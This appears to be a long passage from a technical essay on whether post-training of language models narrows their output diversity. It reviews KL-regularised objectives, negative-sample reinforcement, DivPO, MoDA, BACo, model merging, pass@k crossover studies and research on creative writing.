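GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution "multimodal" only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. By that standard, preserving the base model's lopsided odds counts as a failure. But training hasn't narrowed the range of good outputs, because the odds between the two proofs were just as lopsided before. This half of the result describes conditioning, which is what the quality-control argument requires. Only the result for unequal rewards counts against the argument.

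Some researchers draw a seemingly opposite conclusion from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the original model could give keeps some probability. Both claims are correct under their own definitions, but a user who asks for a second bakery name will in practice never see one with a probability of $10^{-43}$.

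The optimum can also give a rare response more weight. Two responses end up equally likely when

$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta \ln\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}.$$

Suppose the rewards for the bakery names were reversed, with 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.0 for C. At $\beta = 0.1$, their probabilities would be about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The effective number of responses would be almost 3, higher than the 2.5 from conditioning. Reward differences reduce variety when the higher rewards go to responses that are already more likely under the base model, but can increase it when they go to less likely ones.

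### Why actual training can differ from the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, equal rewards should have left the odds of 1 to 2 the same as in the base model. All but one of the runs with the standard objective instead settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. Unless the base model's odds were already extreme, the training process caused much of the collapse.

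Dymetman offers one explanation. With no KL penalty, a pass/fail reward gives the same top score to a model that repeats one correct answer and to a model that uses all of them. The penalty favours the varied model in principle, but some models may be unable to represent the conditioned distribution. A small penalty weight $\beta$ then favours whichever distribution the model can represent that passes most often, and repeating one correct answer is easy to learn.

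In a small example, a model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the last digit matches the first. It chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it can't check for a match, but it always passes if it copies the previous digit each time. At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. Conditioning would have given about half the probability to the six valid sequences with a different middle digit, such as 010. A real language model can use all the text so far, so it is less limited. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

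Researchers disagree about how much the form of the KL term matters. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) blame the usual version for narrowing output, because it strongly discourages responses outside the target distribution but does little to stop a model from dropping responses inside it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model can match the target with either version. Both can be right if real models are flexible enough for some tasks but not for others.

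The final training stage of Olmo 3 shows that collapse is not inevitable. Karouzos and colleagues note that this stage used checkable rewards with no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective protected variety. Average semantic diversity still changed little. But the effect seems to depend heavily on the task. On the school-level word problems of GSM8K, this stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the version with broader training data.

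### How much narrowing quality control justifies

Conditioning has a special status because it is the smallest change that removes every bad response. Let $q$ be any distribution that contains only good responses. Since $p(y) = p(G)\,p_G(y)$ for each of them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_G) - \ln p(G).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the distance from the base model is smallest when $q = p_G$. In the bakery example, this minimum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model that always answered A would also give no bad responses, but its distance would be $\ln(1/0.30)$, or about 1.20. Removing bad responses can explain only 0.69 of this distance.

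Narrowing the distribution beyond conditioning needs a separate justification, and the best candidate is a real difference in quality. If users would notice that output A is better than output B, there is a good reason to give A more often. In mathematics, for example, a reward could also reflect how clearly a correct solution explains its steps. But if a reward model is trained on people's choices, a difference in reward could instead come from a preference for familiar wording.

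A real difference in quality may still be too small to justify suppressing the worse output. In the example, tilting with a reward gap of 0.1 raises the odds of A over B from 2:1 to more than 5:1. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same gap would raise them to about 44,000:1, although A would be no better than before. To defend that result as quality control, a developer would have to show that B is bad enough to withhold from almost everyone, and B's reward of 0.9 out of 1.0 suggests that it isn't.

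The standard for "good" can't settle this on its own. A developer could raise the pass mark until only A qualified, and conditioning would remove B and C as well. The calculation would be correct, but it would hide the developer's decision to treat two good names as failures.

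## Methods that try to cut bad outputs and keep the variety

Ordinary post-training makes responses both better and narrower, but that doesn't prove that better responses have to be narrower. If another method produces responses of the same quality with more variety, then quality control didn't require the extra narrowing, at least for that model and task. A method that gains variety only by losing quality doesn't show this, because it just moves along the same trade-off.

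In theory, a model can avoid bad outputs and keep its variety. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compares an objective that rewards only correctness with one that adds a small reward for answers that differ from one another. Given some assumptions about how answers differ, the best possible model under either objective gives only correct answers, but the best model under the second spreads its probability over more of them. The proof assumes perfect training, so it doesn't show what happens in practice.

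### Penalising only the failures

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards normally makes correct attempts likelier and wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem and a program to check the answers. One version learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms, use both. The percentages of test problems solved were as follows:

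| Training | MATH: 1 attempt | MATH: 256 attempts | AIME 2025: 1 attempt | AIME 2025: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

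On MATH, learning only from wrong attempts produced nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lost none of the base model's coverage at 256 attempts. The model's entropy on test problems stayed close to the base model's, while the entropy of the version that learned only from correct attempts fell quickly. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column amount to a few problems.

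The explanation starts with single tokens. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a wrong attempt contained token $y$, the penalty changes the score $z_v$ of each token $v$ as follows:

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_v$ is the token's current probability. The penalised token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already had. A sensible alternative therefore gains much more than a nonsensical one. Raising the temperature, by contrast, helps every unlikely token.

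Suppose tokens A and B both lead to correct solutions and have probabilities of 50% and 10%, while token W leads to a wrong solution and has a probability of 40%. With a step size of 1, penalising W lowers it to 31%, raises A to 59% and leaves B at about 10%. Rewarding A instead also lowers W to 31%, but it lowers B to 8.9%, because rewarding one token lowers the score of every other token, right or wrong. Training on correct attempts would sometimes reward B, but B comes up only a fifth as often as A.

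The penalty is still not exact targeted suppression. Conditioning would keep the odds of A to B at 5 to 1, but the penalty raises them to about 5.9 to 1. Rewarding A instead raises them to about 6.7 to 1.

Training on correct attempts maximises the total probability of correct answers, while training on wrong attempts minimises the total probability of wrong ones. These goals are mathematically the same because the two totals add up to 1, so the different results must come from practical details, such as learning from only eight attempts at a time. Suppose a model always solves a problem but has two ways of doing it. Training on wrong attempts doesn't change how often the model uses each method, because there are no wrong attempts to learn from. Training on correct attempts favours whichever method happens to appear more often, and over many rounds chance alone can eliminate the other. GX-Chen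 and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they rewarded the numbers 1 and 2 equally.

Reducing the weight on correct attempts to a tenth matched PPO's single-attempt score on MATH and solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts. Because a program judged the answers, this is good evidence that accuracy didn't require the usual loss of coverage. Like other pass@k results, these don't measure how varied the solutions to each problem are.

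The result did not hold in every later test. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training only on wrong attempts did no better at 32 attempts than DAPO, another standard algorithm. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the method works when a model is already strong in a subject, but that a weak model learns more from correct attempts. This fits the mechanism, since giving probability back to the alternatives helps only if the model already favours good ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps.

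Higher entropy is not always useful. *EAPO* (2026) found that penalising failures also kept entropy higher in open-ended question answering, and the answers were longer. But *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) tested two methods designed to promote diversity and found that they raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning. The paper's own method, TAR, generally produced more varied correct answers than GRPO. This comparison is approximate, because each model's score covers only the problems it solved at least twice in eight attempts.

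### Rewarding variety above a threshold

No program can check a story, so methods for creative tasks need another test of quality. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how DPO chooses its training pairs. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
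2. Responses near the top of the range of scores form one group, and those near the bottom form another. If the scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and the threshold is 30%, the groups are those above 0.17 and those below 0.13.
3. The method takes the most unusual response from the top group and the most typical one from the bottom group.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the first to the second.

One option is to measure how unusual a response is by the probability the model assigns to it. This directly opposes the typicality bias in human ratings. A threshold of zero gives ordinary DPO.

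The clearest gain came on a task with a very simple test of quality, where the prompt asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and job in a fixed format. Lanchantin and colleagues drew 10,000 responses from each model and counted the distinct names, cities and jobs among the valid ones. When the models generated new responses throughout training, the average share of distinct values was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with DivPO. Nearly all responses were valid with both methods (99.99% and 99.80%), and the average reward scores were almost the same. DPO's narrowing didn't improve quality on this task, although a valid format doesn't guarantee a plausible person.

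In another task, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. A DivPO model with a threshold of 30% was 74.6% more diverse than the DPO model, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. At any given quality score, though, DivPO was at least as diverse as every alternative, including DPO with other settings and the original model at other temperatures.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers used the five words as prompts for paragraph-long stories:

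| Source of the words | Distinct words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 1% threshold | 709 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% threshold | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 20% threshold | 784 | 0.1603 |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 921 | 0.1528 |

At the same quality score as DPO, DivPO produced one more distinct word. A straight line between DivPO's results at the 10% and 20% thresholds gives about 771 distinct words at the original model's quality score, and the original model produced 766. By this measure, DivPO moved along the trade-off between quality and variety without improving it. A reward model scored quality in all three tasks, and training began from a model that had already lost much of its variety in post-training.

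*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which trains one model to answer as several numbered roles. The model receives six copies of a prompt that differ only in an instruction such as "You are role 3". A reward model scores the six responses, and each response that passes a threshold earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. MoDA sets the threshold for each prompt using the scores of five responses from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages. Without a role number, the trained model gives a single answer as usual.

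The paper reports large gains in diversity along with better general ability, but the second claim rests on benchmarks such as school mathematics, which the model took without role numbers. Scores for the varied responses themselves are less favourable. These are the results for Qwen3-8B before and after training, with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Task | Reasoning | Diversity: before | Diversity: after | Quality: before | Quality: after |
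|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short open-ended requests (NoveltyBench) | No | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| | Yes | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Hypotheses from data (HypoBench) | No | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| | Yes | 0.16 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| Ideas for new papers (PreScience) | No | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| | Yes | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

Diversity rose in all six comparisons, but quality rose in only one. On hypotheses, diversity roughly quadrupled while quality fell by about 6%, a loss many researchers would accept. On short requests with reasoning, quality fell by almost a third. Llama-3.1-8B did better, improving on both measures for short requests and hypotheses.

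One printed example shows how varied answers can drift from the request. The prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. All six of the original model's answers were *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The six roles produced six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but three had titles beginning with "The Night", and one of those was a recent crime thriller by Michael Connelly. A user who wanted the standard classics might prefer the original model.

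Jain and colleagues found that all the training methods they tested made answers more varied even on questions with a single correct answer. They describe this as undesirable.

### Combining the base and tuned models

Training for diversity creates new preferences. A different approach takes variety from the base model and uses the tuned model to control quality. Wang and colleagues built a hybrid of this kind, called BACo. Their base model was about three times as diverse as its tuned version but had a much lower reward score.

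BACo chooses between the base model and the tuned model at each token. In the best version, the tuned model writes punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes if its most likely token has a probability below a chosen threshold, and the tuned model writes otherwise. The base model therefore writes where its probability is spread over several continuations, leaving the more predictable parts to the tuned model. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

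Wang and colleagues compared whole curves of diversity and quality instead of single settings. Averaged over all their tasks and measures, the area under BACo's curve was 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the best alternative and 0.186 for the tuned model at various temperatures. The tuned model alone accounted for more of the best available combinations of diversity and quality overall (39% to BACo's 33%), but BACo accounted for more when diversity meant differences in meaning.

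To compare variety at equal quality, the researchers also set BACo's threshold so that its average reward on open-ended chat requests matched that of *min-p*, a common sampling method, applied to a tuned Llama model. About 15% of BACo's outputs fell in the range they considered really diverse, compared with 8% for min-p. On school mathematics, where answers can be checked, BACo's answers were more varied than the tuned model's at similar accuracy. The annotators rated BACo's outputs higher in quality even though its reward scores were similar, which is the strongest evidence from open-ended tasks that some of the lost variety was good.

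The base model was essential to the result. Combining two tuned models in the same way reduced the area under the curve on *NoveltyBench* from 0.474 to 0.014. Choosing between the base and tuned models at random increased variety mostly in wording. Pushing BACo too far towards variety also made responses end too soon, a familiar failure of base models.

BACo's gains have not carried over consistently to longer stories. *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tested it on four pairs of models. BACo's stories were more diverse than the tuned model's for two pairs and less diverse for the other two, measured by the average distance between embeddings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the stories also scored lower on coherence and relevance.

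Sahu and colleagues then used BACo to create training data, so that writing a response no longer requires running two models. They generated 12,000 responses to writing prompts, put markers around the parts that came from the base model, and used the result to further train models that had already been tuned. After this training, a model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average distance between stories rose from 0.309 to 0.458, and the Vendi score rose from 2.9 to 4.7.

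The paper states that quality didn't suffer, but its scores are mixed. A reward model trained on people's writing preferences gave higher scores to four of the five trained models. A judge model gave all five lower scores for coherence and relevance. Llama's relevance score, for example, fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5. The drop in relevance matters because post-training is supposed to remove off-task text.

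Human judges preferred the trained Llama model for creativity in 70.3% of comparisons. They agreed about quality less often than expected by chance, so the researchers left those ratings out. CreativeInstruct therefore looks like another point on the trade-off, though perhaps one many writers would choose.

*Conformative decoding*, from *Mind the Gap*, also needs no training. It first removes the tokens whose probability under the tuned model is too low, then averages the tuned and base models' log-probabilities for the remaining tokens. If the odds of one word over another are 9 to 1 in the tuned model and even in the base model, the new odds are 3 to 1. This resembles targeted suppression, because the tuned model determines which options are acceptable and the base model helps restore the balance among them.

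Removing the tuned model's unlikely tokens and then averaging its predictions with the base model's increased the diversity of stories for four of five models, all except Llama 3.1 8B. Quality held steady or improved slightly, but it was measured by how closely the stories' embeddings resembled those of human stories, and no people rated them. The gains were modest, partly because the base model has no influence wherever only one token remains after the removal. Averaging before removing the unlikely tokens increased diversity more but often produced poor text.

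Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, instead combined the two models into one. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and they joined the lower layers of the tuned model to the upper layers of the base model. Moving the join changes the balance between quality and diversity. For Llama 2, using more tuned layers generally improved translations and summaries but made them less semantically diverse.

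The merged models usually offered better combinations of quality and variety than changing the temperature did. Sumita and colleagues still describe merging as a way to control the trade-off between the two, and their results support this. They measured quality only for translation and summaries, where users have little need for variety, and did so by automatic comparison with reference texts. For Qwen 2.5, the tuned model scored below its base model, probably because the researchers left out the conversational format it was tuned to use. They warn that merging may remove some of the tuned model's safety training.

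### How much of the narrowing was unnecessary

If even one method preserves variety without lowering quality, the loss of that variety was avoidable. Methods have done this for invented people, mathematics and short open-ended requests, and these successes count against the claim that assistants have to be as narrow as current ones are. If a method fails, the loss may still be avoidable, because a better method might prevent it.

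These experiments don't show that all the narrowing was avoidable. Outside mathematics, none combined the base model's full variety with the tuned model's quality. DivPO and MoDA started from tuned models, so they show only that a developer can recover some variety or avoid losing more. The evidence is weakest for long stories, where the gains were small, the quality scores conflicted or nobody read the results.

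Using reward models as judges could bias the comparison in either direction. If they give familiar text higher scores, as human raters do, they will score unusual responses too low, and responses may have improved even when the scores are equal. BACo's higher ratings from people fit that explanation. But reward models can also fail to penalize a response that doesn't do what the user asked, as CreativeInstruct's falling relevance scores suggest.

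Developers also have practical reasons to accept narrower output. BACo needs both the base model and the post-trained model in memory, and many developers don't release their base models, so outsiders can't use it on those systems. Ordinary post-training may still be the least resource-intensive way to remove bad text. That would justify using it, even though it also removes valuable responses.

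## Whether rare excellent outputs are lost as well

A model's very best responses are too rare to affect its average score, so the average can rise even if they disappear. They are the hardest case for premise 4, the claim that whatever else disappears is worth little, because one brilliant story may be worth more than a hundred competent ones.

The complaint that post-training destroys excellent outputs could mean that they become impossible, rarer, or harder to find. They are unlikely to become impossible because, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. The practical question is therefore what a large but finite number of attempts will produce. Decoding can still rule out an output, since nucleus sampling gives zero probability to every token below its cut-off.

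An output can also become rarer without becoming harder to find. A poem that an assistant almost never writes in response to a plain request may be easy to get with a more specific one. Conversely, an excellent poem may be fairly common in a base model's output but still hard to find, because a reader has to get through a lot of bad text to reach it.

### Why the average can't decide

*Best-of-n* sampling means drawing $n$ responses and keeping the best one. Suppose a base model's stories have quality scores with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A tuned model's stories have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. For a model with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected score of the best story is

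$$\mu + s\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest value in $n$ draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000, which gives these expected scores:

| Stories drawn | Best from the base model | Best from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| 60 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

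The tuned model has the higher expected best up to about 60 draws, and the base model has the higher one after that. The tuned model would win about 92% of comparisons between single stories, but neither that win rate nor the mean shows that the order reverses with more draws. Another tuned model with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 would have an expected best of 13.5 in 1,000 draws, and the base model would never overtake it.

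In this example, whether post-training makes excellent stories rarer depends on what score counts as excellent. Stories that score above 8 make up 2.3% of the base model's output and 7.7% of the tuned model's, so post-training makes them more than three times as common. About one in 740 of the base model's stories scores above 10, compared with about one in 110,000 of the tuned model's, so post-training makes those stories about 150 times rarer. The two models are equally likely to exceed a score of about 8.6.

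The example assumes that scores remain normally distributed far from the mean, where there is little data to check this. If no story could score above 9, for instance, both models would probably reach that limit within 1,000 draws, and the base model's advantage would almost disappear.

It also assumes a judge who always picks the best story. Suppose instead that the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The expected quality of the chosen story is then

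$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_n.$$

With $\sigma = 2$, the base model needs about 110 draws to catch up instead of 60, and with $\sigma = 4$ it needs about 11,000. A judge who prefers familiar text could do even more harm, because those errors would lower the scores of the stories the search is meant to find.

### Problems with a checkable answer

Mathematics and programming come closest to having a perfect judge, because a program can check every attempt. Pass@k is best-of-n sampling in which each answer scores 0 or 1 and the judge never misses a correct one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and the mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion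 parameters.

The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, over one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

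With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's correct answers to AIME competition problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model, so its lower randomness doesn't fully explain the gap.

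Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find known solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They tested this on only two problems, which is little evidence for a general limit on what training can do.

#### Replies that training can widen the range

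Several later studies found problems that became solvable through reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote programming puzzles based on an old Flash game about sorting robots, using a syntax they invented. A small tuned Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in a chosen family within 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress because the model produced none.

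Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test its program passed, and after this warm-up they rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Accuracy then rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving the whole family of problems. They also found that training mainly sharpened existing skills when the problems were easier or the training set-up was weaker, so their result doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' findings about ordinary training.

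They also cite ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer, as evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves. Its gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak, such as puzzles made of letters on a grid. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled setting. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16 attempts.

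*KARL* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, reports that the best of two attempts by a trained model beat the best of 16 by its starting model, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. But 16 attempts are too few to rule out the starting model overtaking the trained one with more attempts. In the invented story example, the best of two tuned stories has a higher expected score than the best of ten from the base model (7.4 to 7.1), although the base model wins with enough draws.

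In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a model began solving some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number of others in the same training run. A fall in the total number of solvable problems can therefore hide gains. However, a problem that the base model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256, so some problems that seem newly solvable may only have become easier.

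They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Models usually make about eight attempts at each problem during training. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.$$

Further training can narrow a model's answers while barely improving its accuracy. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

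Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with no successes yet. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 28.5% to 37.1%. Its coverage at 256 attempts stayed at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a standard method had reduced it to 68.7%. At least for this model, higher accuracy didn't require losing rare solutions.

#### The position in 2026

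Many reported crossovers may be too small to distinguish from chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine publicly available models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to fall behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts. Only one of those crossovers passed Yang's statistical test, and it passed narrowly and failed after a correction for the number of tests.

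The maximum response length also affects the result, because a response that runs out of space before giving an answer counts as wrong. For one model, the crossover was absent with a limit of 8,000 tokens and statistically clear with a limit of 32,000. With the shorter limit, the starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses, and the trained model in 12.2%.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The figures are the trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points:

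| Trained model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The ProRL project's model had provided evidence that training widens the range of problems a model can solve, but here it solved slightly fewer problems than its starting model. The two findings are compatible because the earlier gains were on puzzles and this loss was on competition mathematics. The four trained models came from two starting models, one of each size. Both starting models had already been trained on another model's worked solutions, so the table shows the effect of reinforcement learning alone, not post-training as a whole.

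The losses were concentrated in a few problems. ProRL's model never solved 33 problems that its starting model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, but it did solve about 11 that the starting model had not. The effect was uneven even between two AIME problems that the starting model had each solved 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

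On such lost problems, the trained model usually gave a complete answer, and more than half of its answers to a problem were often the same wrong one. Its output narrowed to bad answers, which is the opposite of what the quality-control argument describes. In an earlier test with a shorter response limit, Yang sampled ProRL's model 4,352 times on each of 22 lost problems, and 13 remained unsolved. If the model's true success rate on one of those 13 were above 0.07%, it would fail all 4,352 times less than 5% of the time. The model may still be able to solve these problems, but few users would ever see a solution.

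One explanation is that the lost solutions rarely appear during training. A correct approach that appears in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of being absent from a given set of eight. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model can settle on a wrong approach before the rare correct one appears in training.

The training method also affects whether rare excellent outputs are lost. Yang trained one small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in several ways and tested the results on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. The versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts, and by the last attempt they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems by the end.

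In experiments on checkable tasks, reinforcement learning sometimes makes rare successes much rarer, but it can also enable a model to find solutions it couldn't find before. Most of these experiments used fairly small models. They also measured only whether an answer was correct, and a correct solution isn't necessarily an excellent one.

### The rare end of written work

No program can pick out an excellent poem, so research on writing must rely on indirect evidence. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) asked how much of a model's range appears when it writes a very large number of poems. They paired 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had language models write the requests, and collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 tuned models.

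The poems were very repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". When asked for a haiku about prison, one model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and another company's model began with "Cold steel walls confine".

Each model still rhymed at least 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other, and the highest count was 6,929. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50% of all the times a pair appeared in a poem, compared with about 12% in a collection of published human poems.

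The comparison with human poems probably exaggerates the difference. The human collection contained only 1,442 poems, compared with roughly 70,000 from each model. In a small collection, many pairs appear only once or twice, which spreads the total more evenly. The human poems also had a different mix of forms and subjects.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied poems but seldom do. This is good evidence that unusual rhymes are still possible after post-training. But a reader who asked for one poem a day would wait about 190 years for a rhyme that appears once in 70,000 poems. A prompt that asks for something unusual may greatly shorten the wait, and Matthews and Hamilton advise users to be specific if they want originality.

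The study can't show that post-training made those rhymes rarer, because it included no base models. It also makes no claim about the quality of the poems. A large number of rare outputs doesn't guarantee excellent ones, since some of the rarest words were mistakes, such as "unrelentless", which appeared in 20 poems by Qwen models.

#### Comparison with professional writers

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 language models, including base models, on stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, each model continued the text for as many tokens as the author's next sentence. The study then used the same model to measure how surprising the author's sentence and the model's continuation were, meaning how low a probability the model gave the tokens on average.

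The professional writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' own. For most pairs of base and post-trained models, the ratio was higher after post-training. On the *New Yorker* stories, it rose from 2.21 to 3.90 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but it barely changed for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. Since the base models also had ratios above 2, post-training can't be the only reason that models write more predictably than professionals.

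A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to someone else's, so the method itself creates part of the gap. Sui therefore relies mainly on measuring how much the story so far raises the probability of the next sentence. By this measure, too, the models' sentences were more predictable than the authors', but the effect of post-training was less consistent. On the *New Yorker* stories, the gap widened in seven of the eleven pairs of base and tuned models, narrowed in three and stayed the same in one.

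More surprising text also isn't necessarily better. Sui scored the passages with a reward model trained on experts' preferences, and the average correlation between surprise and quality was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in quality, though the paper's conclusion calls the link strong. The link is probably real, since it appeared in most of the models and datasets, but it is too weak to show that post-training removes excellent writing along with surprising writing.

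In the four poetry contests run by West and Potts, the base model always produced the most original poem, which is more direct evidence that some rare outputs are valuable. But restoring novelty may not be enough to recover them. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) tested methods for increasing variety and measured the quality of a model's most novel outputs. Most of the methods made these outputs more novel but lowered their quality. Only min-p sampling improved their quality, and it reduced novelty.

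Further training may be more effective. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only a prompt with examples, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were trained on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the models' writing in 62% of comparisons. Ordinary post-training evidently doesn't permanently prevent models from writing this well. But the extra training also taught the models a lot about each author, so the result doesn't show that they could already write this well without it.

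### Brilliance and reliability

The strongest argument for base models is that much of their value lies in rare completions, which averages and small samples miss. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the essayist Gwern makes a related argument. He blames post-training for chatbots' dull prose and argues that their output sets only a lower limit on what the underlying model can write, because "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He adds that fiction he got from GPT-3 in 2020 still reads well, even though later models are far better at most other things.

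The point about lower limits is sound, and it applies to every study that draws a few responses per prompt. But it doesn't show how far above the limit a model's best writing is. Gwern infers that the underlying model must be much better, but a dull sample is equally compatible with one that is only slightly better. Memorable samples from an old model are also weak evidence of how often it wrote well if someone picked them from many others.

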